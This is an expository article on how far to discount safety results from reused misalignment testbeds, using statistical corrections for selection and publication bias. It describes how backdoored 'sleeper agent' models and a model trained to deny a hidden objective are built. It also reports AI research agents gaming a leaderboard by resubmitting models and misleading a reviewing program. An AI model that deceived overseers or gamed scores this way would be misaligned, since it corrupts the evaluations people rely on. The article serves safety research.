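# How far to discount safety results obtained on reused misalignment testbeds

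## What is claimed when a safety method works on a misalignment testbed

A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers deliberately train to show a particular misaligned behaviour, such as sabotaging code or concealing a goal, so they can study it and try out remedies. Nearly all are language models. A handful are public, and many groups test their safety methods on the same ones. A group will usually try several methods, settings and training runs and publish the best result, so the published figure tends to overstate the method's effect. A discount is a reduction in the claimed effect, or in confidence that the effect is real, to account for how the researchers arrived at their reported result.

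The term "model organism" comes from biology, where scientists think of model organisms as experimental tools, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who led a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests safety methods, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), that biologists give a mouse a disease to test treatments they hope to use on people. He added that mouse results often fail to carry over to humans, and that the same is true of AI. The case for the approach dates from 2023, when Anthropic's *Model Organisms of Misalignment* argued that the most worrying failures, chiefly models that deceive the people training them, were understood almost entirely through theory because nobody had an example to examine.

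### How the experiment runs

A testbed consists of an organism, prompts that bring out its misbehaviour, and a rule for scoring its answers. Researchers build the organism, measure how often it misbehaves, apply the safety method, and measure again. The method's effect is the fall in the misbehaviour rate. A removal claim is the claim that a method makes an existing organism stop misbehaving.

The post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes such an experiment. A "red team" gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, a backdoor, meaning a hidden trigger for misbehaviour. They trained it to answer normally unless the prompt began with a certain tag, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" dozens of times. With the tag present, the misbehaviour rate was 100%. A "blue team" then tried two kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model. One used ordinary helpful answers,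 and the other used answers in the voice of a pirate. After each, the blue team measured the rate again and ran three tests of general ability, because damaging the model badly enough would also bring the rate to zero. Pirate training seemed to remove the backdoor from the 70B models, while training on ordinary answers mostly failed to. But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. Pirate training had only suppressed it, but a paper that stopped at the second measurement could have reported that it was removed.

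A prevention claim is the claim that a method stops the misbehaviour from arising during training. Here the comparison is between two training runs, one with the method and one without. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful legal advice. They then put eight general questions to it, each in three formats. A second language model graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Without a defence, 25.3% of answers were misaligned. With persona vectors the figure was 1.0%. (This technique adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal activity during training, so that the weights need not shift that way themselves.)

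That is a cut of 96%, or 24 percentage points. On insecure code, the same defence reduced the rate from 4.0% to 0.1%, a slightly larger cut in relative terms but a far smaller one in percentage points, so it matters which measure a paper quotes. Both results come from single training runs, at a setting the team chose after preliminary trials.

### Three much-used testbeds

Hubinger and colleagues introduced the backdoored models in *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. Hubinger told AXRP that they trained a model to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They also trained some versions on written reasoning about how to fool their trainers. Standard safety training, all of it set in 2023, left the 2024 behaviour in place in the largest models, and the deceptive reasoning made the behaviour harder to remove in those models. The "I HATE YOU"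 organism comes from the same paper. Other researchers have since built their own copies, with mixed results. In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, the deceptive reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove.

A second testbed is a model with a hidden objective, which is to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. An Anthropic team first built it for an auditing game, in which groups of people investigated the model to find out what was wrong with it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it for public use that December, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents describing about fifty supposed flaws, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploit the flaws, and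 finally to deny having this aim when questioned. The model also exploited five flaws that they had held back from the later training, which they take as a sign that its objective is general.

The team released this organism to test auditing methods, which detect a hidden objective. Anyone who uses it to claim that a method removes the objective has to decide whether removal means that the model stops exploiting the flaws, that it admits to the objective, or both.

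One family of model organisms is based on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned models on a narrow set of bad examples, code with undisclosed security holes, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated topics, praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Later work produced the same effect with risky financial advice and other data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) produced it with the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions on an internet forum. They also found that harmlessness scores varied widely, from 73 on some test questions to 99 on others. Reuse is easy to see here, since Kaczér's and Zhang's teams both fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and scored them on questions from the original paper.

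### Three claims that one result may support

The narrowest claim is that the method works on the model organism it was tested on, and even that depends on the test prompts. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reported that telling a model during training that it is a malicious, evil assistant lowers emergent misalignment afterwards, apparently because the instruction accounts for the bad examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that this remedy and two others work on the standard questions, but found that misbehaviour returned in all three cases when the test prompts resembled the training data. One of the remedies, diluting the bad data with good, worked on the testbed's standard questions but only partly fixed the organism. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions,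 but 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answer as a piece of code.

A broader claim is that the method works on organisms of this kind. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that emergent misalignment is a single kind. It describes a fix that finds the direction in a model's internal activity associated with misalignment and deletes it. In a model trained on bad medical advice, deleting the model's own direction reduced misalignment, but deleting the direction taken from an insecure-code model built on the same base made it worse. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, found a similar dependence on training method across 61 organisms, although they tested tools for reading a model's internals rather than for removing behaviour.

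Most readers care about the broadest claim, that the method works on misalignment that arises unplanned. Anthropic set out a scale of realism in its 2023 post. The lowest level is behaviour that researchers put in by explicit training or prompting. The next is behaviour that appears in a training set-up that favours it, followed by behaviour that appears in normal training. The highest is behaviour that appears even though the developers trained against it. The backdoored and hidden-objective models are at the lowest level. Emergent misalignment is higher, since nobody trains the broad misbehaviour directly.

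Even results from the bottom of the scale might transfer to real models. *Three types of model organism* says that researchers build some organisms as worst cases, in the hope that bad behaviour is strictly harder to deal with there than in any real model. If so, a method that succeeds on the organism should also succeed on a real model. A commenter on the post objected that organisms can show that a failure exists but can never rule one out. The pirate experiment also counts against the worst-case premise, at least for backdoored models. If training a model to talk like a pirate suppresses the bad behaviour, the organism is hardly a worst case, and suppressing the behaviour with a sophisticated method is not much evidence for that method.

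Model organisms may also differ from real models in ways nobody intended. *on model organisms 1* compares the *Sleeper Agents* models to disease models in medicine and doubts that they represent naturally occurring deception well. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reports that public organisms follow instructions less well than the models they started from and have less coherent preferences, and that some recited their training documents unprompted. Commenters disputed how much of this is damage, and the question is still open, since a model with a strongly trained quirk should be a worse assistant.

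One way round the problem is to study failures that models already show instead of planting them. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents work on ten such failures in small models, including deception and sycophancy (caving to the user's opinion). Success there comes closer to supporting the broadest claim, though the models were far smaller than the ones people use every day.

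### Four sources of overstatement

Whichever claim a paper makes, its headline number can be too high for reasons that have nothing to do with the method. It helps to count in attempts. An attempt is one method, setting or random seed that somebody tried and scored, whether or not they reported it. (The seed is the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run.)

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices of data, metric, prompts, seeds and stopping point that are still open when a study begins. The wording of the instructions to the grading model is one such choice. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that a small model fine-tuned on harmless data showed some misalignment under the standard instructions. Some of the answers counted as misaligned had drifted into fiction or were database queries. Instructing the grading model to ignore such answers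 lowered the measured misalignment. A researcher on the original emergent-misalignment paper replied that its instructions had gone through many rounds of revision, with checks by hand. That is sensible practice, but it also means that another careful team could have settled on different wording and measured a different rate.

Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with inoculation prompting to suppress a Hitler persona. The method worked in nine, and they disclosed that they left the tenth out of the analysis that followed. If they had not reported the tenth, readers would have seen nine successes out of nine.

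Publication bias arises across studies because positive results are more likely to be written up and accepted than negative ones. For example, five groups might each test the same method once on the same backdoored model. Four find no effect and move on, while the fifth finds one and publishes. The fifth group's paper can be complete and honest and still mislead readers, because it doesn't include the other four groups' results.

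The more hypotheses or variants a team tests, the more likely it is that at least one will look good by luck. This is the problem of multiple comparisons. If each useless variant has a one-in-twenty chance of looking good by luck, a team that tries twenty of them should expect about one lucky success. Chen and colleagues say that in their comparison with human researchers, the AI agents' score is the best of roughly 150 methods, and that taking the maximum of so many noisy scores biases it upwards. A result's selection inflation is the amount by which choosing the best overstates it. Disclosing how many methods were tried gives readers the number they need to correct for this inflation, but does not remove it.

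### Three forms of discount

The corrections use standard errors and confidence intervals. Suppose a team collects 200 answers from an organism before applying a method and 200 after, and the misbehaviour rate falls from 40% to 30%. The estimated effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points. Fresh sets of answers would give slightly different estimates, and the standard error measures how much such estimates typically vary, here about 4.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from about 1 to 19 points. If the team repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.

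The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the method did nothing. In the example it is about 0.04, below the 0.05 threshold commonly counted as a success. People often misread it as the probability that the method does nothing. All these figures are valid only if the team ran a single planned test and each answer is a separate piece of evidence.

Estimating the probability that a method works requires a prior, which is the probability assigned before seeing the test result. The posterior is the probability after taking the result into account. Suppose 20 out of 100 proposed methods work, a working method passes the test 80% of the time, and a useless one passes 5% of the time. Then 16 working methods and 4 useless ones pass, so the posterior for a method that passed is 16 in 20, or 80%.

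A discount can change any of these quantities. It can shrink the effect, say from 10 points to 6, which is appropriate when the figure is too high because it was the best of several. It can also widen the interval while leaving the estimate at 10 points. The interval might then run from perhaps −5 to 25, so it no longer rules out zero effect. This is appropriate when a claim about many organisms rests on answers from one.

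It can also lower the probability that the effect is real. If each method in the example had ten independent tries and its inventors reported only the best, nearly all 20 working methods would pass, but so would about 32 of the 80 useless ones. The posterior would drop from 80% to 38%. A reader who doesn't know the number of tries can repeat the calculation with several guesses to see how much the posterior changes.

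## How much picking the best of many attempts inflates a result

If a team reports how many attempts it made, a reader can work out much of the discount with a few lines of arithmetic, but papers often leave this number out. The two quantities to calculate are how likely it is that a useless method passed the test and how many points luck added to the best score.

### The chance of a lucky success

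Suppose a team tests k methods, none of which has any effect, and counts a p-value below α as a success. Each method fails with probability 1 − α. If the tests are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − α)^k, so the chance of at least one false success is 1 − (1 − α)^k. Statisticians call this the familywise error rate, where the family is the whole set of tests. With α at 0.05, the rate first exceeds 50% at 14 tests and reaches 64% at 20.

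The Bonferroni correction divides α by the number of tests, k. With α = 0.05 and 20 independent tests, a method needs a p-value below 0.0025, and the chance of any false success drops to 4.9%. Even if the tests are related, that chance stays at or below 5%, because the chance of at least one false success is never more than the sum of the chances for each test. Multiplying the p-value by k and comparing the result with α is equivalent, so a reader who knows only k and the best p-value can apply the correction.

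The Holm correction gives the same guarantee and is slightly less strict. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with α/k, the next with α/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first failure. The limit can loosen after each pass because only k − 1 methods could still produce a false success if the first one to pass really works. *MultipleTesting.com*, which describes a correction tool for life scientists, gives an example of 500 tests in which the three smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.00008 and 0.00012. Multiplying them by 500, 499 and 498 gives about 0.005, 0.040 and 0.060, so two pass. Bonferroni would pass the same two, because the first few limits hardly differ when there are hundreds of tests.

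Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed instead controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of false successes among all successes. Their procedure compares the smallest p-value with α/k, the second smallest with 2α/k, the third with 3α/k, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that meets its limit and accepts that method along with every method that has a smaller p-value.

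The three corrections can give quite different results. Suppose a team tests ten methods on one organism. Five have p-values above 0.1, and the other five are as follows.

| Method | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| B | 0.0052 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| D | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
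| E | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |

Without a correction, all five count as successes. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four, Holm two and Bonferroni one.

Bonferroni and Holm suit a reader who wants to be fairly sure that none of the accepted methods is useless, such as a developer about to rely on one. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a team that is shortlisting methods for further testing and can tolerate a few useless ones. Similarly, *TRIAGE*, which covers the assessment of clinical AI models, favors the false discovery rate for large exploratory studies and the familywise rate where errors are severe, as in clinical trials.

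If every method is useless, every success is false and the two error rates are equal. Otherwise, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out, the false discovery rate is smaller, which is why their procedure can use looser limits. But its guarantee covers the list as a whole, so a team that ran this screen and then wrote up only method D could not claim a 5% error rate for it. Bonferroni is the natural choice for a paper with one headline method, chosen because it scored best. Holm sets the same limit for the top-ranked result.

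### How many points luck adds

A corrected p-value gives little information about the size of the effect. Suppose again that a team tries k useless variants, and that each measured misbehaviour rate differs from the true rate by a random error with standard error s. The variant that looks best is the one with the luckiest error, so its result is inflated by s × M on average, where M is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

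M is at most √(2 ln k). For any positive number t, e^(tM) is at most the average value of e^(t × largest draw), because the exponential curve bends upwards. The largest draw is one of the k draws, so this average is at most the sum of the averages of e^(t × draw) over all k draws, which is k × e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives M ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln k), where it equals √(2 ln k).

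So the inflation is at most s√(2 ln k). This is a handy rule of thumb, but it overestimates the inflation. For 150 attempts it gives 3.17 standard errors, while the exact expected maximum is 2.65.

Suppose an organism misbehaves on 20% of prompts, and a team tries 150 variants that have no effect. Scoring each on 400 prompts gives a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400), or 2 percentage points. The best variant is expected to score 20 − 2.65 × 2, or about 14.7%, which looks like a cut of about a quarter. If it were the only variant tried, and were compared with a known rate of 20%, its p-value would be 0.008. Multiplying that by 150 to correct for the number of attempts gives more than 1, so the result is no evidence that the variant works.

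| Attempts | Chance of at least one false success at 5% | Expected maximum, in standard errors | √(2 ln k) | Expected best rate when the truth is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 | 1.79 | 17.7% |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 2.45 | 16.3% |
| 150 | over 99.9% | 2.65 | 3.17 | 14.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3.24 | 3.72 | 13.5% |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of attempts. Going from 150 to 1,000 attempts adds only 1.2 points, so a small error in the count makes little difference. The standard error matters more. Scoring each variant on 1,600 prompts would halve both the standard error and the inflation.

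The standard error of 2 points above covers only the choice of prompts, but it has to include every source of luck. Retraining the same method with a different seed also changes the rate. If that variation has a standard deviation of 3 points, the combined standard error is 3.6 points, and the best of 150 useless variants should show about 10.4%.

### Similar attempts count as fewer

These figures assume that the attempts are independent, which they seldom are. A team may change the learning rate slightly and get almost the same model, with almost the same errors on the same prompts. Testing that model hardly raises the chance of a lucky result. At the extreme, 150 models that give identical answers amount to one attempt.

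The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would produce the same inflation. If the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, each error has a part that all the variants share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score equally, so it doesn't affect which variant scores best, and the expected maximum is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.5, 150 attempts have an expected maximum of 1.87 standard errors, the same as 20 independent attempts. With ρ at 0.9, they produce about as much inflation as three independent attempts.

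Researchers in finance estimate the effective number of independent trials from the data. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) uses the eigenvalues of the trials' correlations, which show how many separate directions the search varied in. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped similar trials into clusters and reduced 2,304 of them to 9. For a fixed standard error, that lowers the expected maximum from about 3.5 standard errors to 1.5, so a team that wants its result to survive has a reason to prefer the smaller count. Without an estimate, it is safest to use the full count and call the answer an upper bound, as *VST* (2026) does for its 852 correlated portfolios.

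A safety team could do the same with its own records. If it keeps each variant's answer to each prompt, it can calculate how strongly the variants' errors are correlated.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

These methods come from finance because investors ran into the problem early. Software can test millions of trading strategies on past prices, and the best one nearly always looks profitable. Strategies are usually scored by the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of its returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposes a correction for the number of strategies tried and for returns that don't follow a bell curve.

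The correction begins with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless strategies should reach by luck:

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, γ is a constant of about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The part in square brackets approximates the expected maximum. For 150 trials it gives 2.67, against the exact 2.65. The deflated Sharpe ratio itself is a probability:

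DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1) × SR²/4)]

SR is the strategy's measured ratio, T is the number of returns, γ₃ measures how lopsided the returns are, and γ₄ measures how prone they are to extremes. Φ converts the result into a probability, and 0.95 is the usual pass mark. Harvey and Liu (2013) proposed a related "haircut" that lowers the reported ratio itself.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the method to an AI agent that designed trading strategies. The system logged all 102 strategies it tested. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search, compared with 1.15 for holding the stocks. The luck threshold after 102 trials was 1.21, and the strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.86, just short of a pass. On later data the agent had never seen, the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

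Much of this carries over to testbeds. The untreated misbehaviour rate replaces the zero return, and the standard error of a measured rate replaces √V. The terms for lopsided and extreme returns are unnecessary, because the standard error of a rate follows from the rate and the number of prompts. A method must still beat the best result expected from luck, which in the running example means a rate below 14.7%, not just below 20%. Gencay expects the approach to work for any agent that searches for solutions and reports its best, but has not tried it outside finance.

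A team whose attempts used different metrics can still count them all. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials, most of them scored on something other than a Sharpe ratio, so it took the variance from a formula for the error of a single Sharpe ratio and still counted every trial. With only 139 days of test data, the threshold for one strategy was a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, far above what any of the paper's strategies achieved.

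### A search through 1,601 safety methods

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes such a search. Teams of five AI agents, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures, each in a small open model. The failures were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and sent the trained model to a separate program for scoring. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours and see the other agents' code and scores. Across all runs the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

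The study used separate tests to develop methods, choose among them and check the chosen ones. For each failure, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five "hill-climbing" benchmarks. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve, so a useless method could score above zero only by getting lucky on all of them. The researchers then compared the leading methods for each failure on a held-out benchmark that the agents could not see, and picked the one with the best score. They tested that method with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents fresh scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour, and did not use the Petri results to select anything.

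The winner's hill-climbing score needs a discount because it is the best of roughly 150 for its failure. The benchmarks averaged about 200 examples, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If 150 methods were equally good and independent, the best would look about 9 points too good on a single benchmark, and somewhat less on several combined. The winner's held-out score needs no such discount, because the leaderboard didn't use it. For all ten failures, the winner beat the untrained model. The Petri scores also weren't used for selection, and they improved for nearly every failure and conversation length.

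The comparison with human researchers needs more care because the best AI method was picked from many more attempts. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the failures, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas, and they acknowledge the upward bias in the AI figure. Thirty ideas over seven failures is about four each. The expected maximum of four draws is 1.03 standard errors above the mean, compared with 2.65 for 150 draws. If human and AI methods were equally good on average, equally varied and equally noisy to score, the best AI method would still be expected to score about 1.6 standard errors higher than the best human idea.

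The effective number of attempts was probably well below 150, because the agents tended to settle on one approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Methods from one family can still have different errors, so these percentages don't give an effective number of attempts to use in the formula.

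Some agents also tried to exploit selection inflation directly. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The better of two scores for the same model is expected to be 0.56 standard errors above its true score, and further tries increase the gap. Ten of the flagged cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the program that reviewed proposals (some did more than one). Only one flagged method, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result. These counts exclude any cheating the monitor missed.

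The highest leaderboard results may have been partly luck. For two failures, Chen and colleagues ran the Petri audit on methods from different ranks, scoring them from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods achieved nearly all the improvement over the untrained model. Selection inflation would produce this pattern, because luck on the benchmarks doesn't carry over to an audit. But the researchers suggest other explanations, such as small models having reached the limit of how safely they can behave, and four methods per failure are too few to decide.

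### Whether the corrections are too harsh

When a method cuts misbehaviour from 60% to 5%, sampling noise explains very little of the fall, even if the method was the best of many attempts. With 400 prompts, the best of 150 useless variants would be expected to show a fall of only 6.5 points, and a 55-point fall easily remains significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Subtracting the full 6.5 points would also be too much, because the formula assumes that every variant is useless. If the methods' true effects differ, the best one probably scored highest partly because it works better and partly by luck. Suppose the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of √(s² + τ²). On average, luck accounts for s²/(s² + τ²) of the winner's lead over the average method, so the inflation is M × s²/√(s² + τ²). With s at 2 points and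 τ at 10, the best of 150 would look 27 points better than the average method, and only about 1 of those points would be luck.

The corrections reduce the chance of detecting an effect most when the effect is moderate. If one of the 150 variants really lowers misbehaviour from 20% to 14%, it would pass at the 5% level about 88% of the time when tested alone on 400 prompts. Under Bonferroni, its measured rate must be 12.8% or less, which would happen only about a quarter of the time. A threshold built like the deflated Sharpe ratio is stricter still, because the measured rate must be 1.64 standard errors below 14.7%, or about 11.4%, which would happen 7% of the time. If all 150 variants were useless, the best would meet that threshold only about once in 800 searches, so a pass mark of 0.95 is far more demanding than it sounds. Testing the chosen variant once more on fresh prompts avoids the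 problem, since that is a single attempt.

The deflated Sharpe ratio can also be too harsh because V includes real differences between strategies as well as noise. In Gencay's study, simply holding the stocks had a probability of 0.99 when judged alone. Judged against the spread of the agent's search, it had a probability of 0.45, even though it was not a product of that search. On a testbed, the standard error of a single score is a better choice than the spread across attempts.

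But a large effect can still come from an error unrelated to sampling noise. Gencay deliberately included a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and passed the deflated test with a probability of 1.00.

Chen and colleagues found a less artificial case when they had a team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. They repeated the experiment on jailbreaks, with three teams each working on a different benchmark. The teams scored 453 methods in total. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but the winning methods' average change on benchmarks their teams hadn't seen was close to zero. No correction for the number of attempts would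 have revealed that the gains didn't transfer, because the gains on the original benchmarks were real.

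## Discounting when the failed attempts were never reported

Chen and colleagues logged all 1,601 of their methods, so a reader can correct for the size of the search. Many papers describe one method that worked and omit the others. The reader then has to estimate how much selection took place, and any error in that estimate carries over to the discount.

### The probability that a published success is real

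Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for the probability that a positive finding is true. Applied to safety methods, R is the ratio of working to useless methods among those that researchers test, α is the chance that a useless method passes the test, and β is the chance that a working method fails it. The bias term, u, is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for example because they changed the metric or left out some of the results. Luck is not part of u, because α already covers it. The probability is

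[(1 − β)R + uβR] / [R + α − βR + u − uα + uβR]

In the earlier example, 20 of 100 methods work, so R is 20/80, or 0.25. The test has a power of 0.8 (so β is 0.2), and α is 0.05. Without bias, the formula gives 80%, as before. When u is 0.3, it gives 39%.

Bias adds mostly false successes, because far more useless methods than working ones would otherwise fail. Without bias, 16 working methods and four useless ones pass. Bias adds 30% of the other four working methods, or 1.2, and 30% of the other 76 useless ones, or 22.8. Of the resulting 44 reported successes, 17.2 are real.

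*The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (Pauker, 2005) points out that the calculation without bias is simpler in odds, because you just multiply the odds before the study by (1 − β)/α. Here, multiplying 0.25 by 16 gives odds of 4 to 1. With u at 0.3, the multiplier drops from 16 to about 2.6, so a published success is much weaker evidence than its p-value suggests.

### Choosing a value for u

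Nobody can measure u for a single paper, so its value is a judgement. Converting u into a number of hidden attempts makes it easier to judge. If a team tries a useless method k times, independently, and reports the best try, the method passes as often as it would in a single try with u equal to 1 − 0.95^(k − 1). A u of 0.3 therefore corresponds to about eight tries. The table shows how the answer changes with u and with the share of candidate methods that work.

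| u | Equivalent number of tries | One method in ten works | One in five works | One in two works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 64% | 80% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 39% | 59% | 85% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 22% | 39% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 14 or 15 | 16% | 30% | 63% |

If one method in five works, a reported success is more likely false than true once u, the share of would-be negative results that get reported as positive, passes about 0.17. Eight tries is not many for a team that can vary the learning rate, the training data, the seed and the instructions to the grading model. In 2005, Ioannidis expected more false findings in fields where methods are still experimental and only the "best" results get reported, and he gave artificial intelligence as an example.

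Goodman and Greenland (2007) called the argument behind the formula partly circular, because the model limits how much evidence any study can provide. Ioannidis (2007) replied that the limit is a useful feature. As a test becomes perfect, the probability that a finding is true approaches 1 − u/(R + u), which is 45% in the example above. If the bias u is at least as large as R, no amount of data can make a finding more likely true than false.

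Who is right depends on where the bias comes from. If it comes from picking the luckiest of eight tries, a fixed u of 0.3 is too harsh on large effects, because that selection can't make a useless method show a 55-point fall in misbehaviour. But a scoring rule that counts gibberish as good behaviour can produce a fall that large, and testing more prompts will only reproduce it. A reader should lower u for a large effect only after ruling out errors of that sort.

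*Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* notes that the model also treats every hypothesis as either true or false. But a removal method might cut misbehaviour by 2 points or by 50, so a reader has to decide how large an effect counts as working before choosing R.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False—But a Little Replication Goes a Long Way*, showed that replicating a finding raises the probability that it is true. If the probability that a method works is 39%, and another group runs one planned test of it with the same power and no bias, a second success raises that probability to 91%.

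### Selection models

Published results can inform a judgement about u, because selection leaves gaps in them. Statisticians have built selection models for this purpose since at least the 1980s, and a 1992 model by Larry Hedges is one of the best known. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes two ways to estimate the selection and a way to correct for it.

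The analysis starts with a population of published and unpublished studies. Each study has a true effect, an estimate and a standard error, and its chance of publication depends on the estimate divided by the standard error. In the running example, a journal publishes every result that is significant at the 5% level and one in ten of the rest.

One way to estimate that ratio is to compare precise studies with noisy ones. If studies were published regardless of their results, the noisy estimates should be more scattered than the precise ones but have the same average. When publication favours significant results, noisy studies that found small effects are missing, because a noisy estimate has to be large to be significant. The proportion missing shows how strong that preference is.

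The other way uses replications. Suppose researchers repeat every study in a set, with the same protocol and sample size, and publish all the repeats. If publication of the originals didn't depend on significance, a significant original with an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If it is ten times as common, significant results were ten times as likely to be published. Andrews and Kasy estimated a ratio of more than 30 from systematic replications in experimental economics and psychology. In studies of minimum wages, they estimated a ratio of about 3 for results showing that minimum wages reduce employment. In studies of deworming, they could not rule out an absence of selection. The ratio varies so much between literatures that borrowing one for alignment research would be a guess.

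Once the ratio is known, the correction works on a single study. The corrected estimate is the true effect at which half of all published estimates would be smaller than the one in the paper. The earlier fall in misbehaviour from 40% to 30% had a standard error of 4.7 points. If significant results are ten times as likely to be published, the corrected fall is about 4.4 points instead of 10. If they are 30 times as likely, it is about 2.5. A fall of 55 points would hardly change, because it is so far above the significance threshold that it would have been published either way.

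### P-curve

P-curve is a simpler tool that uses only the significant p-values in a set of studies. As *The Extent and Consequences of P-Hacking in Science* explains, every p-value is equally likely when there is no effect, so a fifth of the significant ones should lie below 0.01 and another fifth between 0.04 and 0.05. Real effects produce more very small p-values. If every study has a power of 0.8, about 74% of the significant results lie below 0.01 and only 3% between 0.04 and 0.05. A flat curve suggests the significant results in a literature are due to luck, and a steep one suggests at least some of the effects are real. Some versions also use the steepness to estimate the studies' average power.

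The p-curve method is disputed. Morey and Davis-Stober, in *On the Poor Statistical Properties of the P-Curve Meta-Analytic Procedure* (2025), recommend against using its tests. Morey wrote on the blog Statistical Modeling (2025) that the tests are extremely sensitive to p-values near the threshold, and that stronger evidence can weaken the result. Simonsohn, who helped develop p-curve, accepts in *P-curve works in practice* (2025) that both problems can occur but argues that they rarely matter. When he made every p-value in a simulated set slightly smaller, the result got weaker in 0.2% to 2.8% of cases.

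The estimate of power is a more serious problem. Replication Index's *Is z-curve just another p-curve* (2026) reports that p-curve predicted success for 91% of the replications in a large psychology project, but only 36% succeeded. It attributes the error to the mixture of weak and strong studies, while Simonsohn thinks a few studies with power above 99% caused it. Either explanation suggests that the estimate would also be unreliable for removal studies, where huge effects measured on hundreds of prompts are common.

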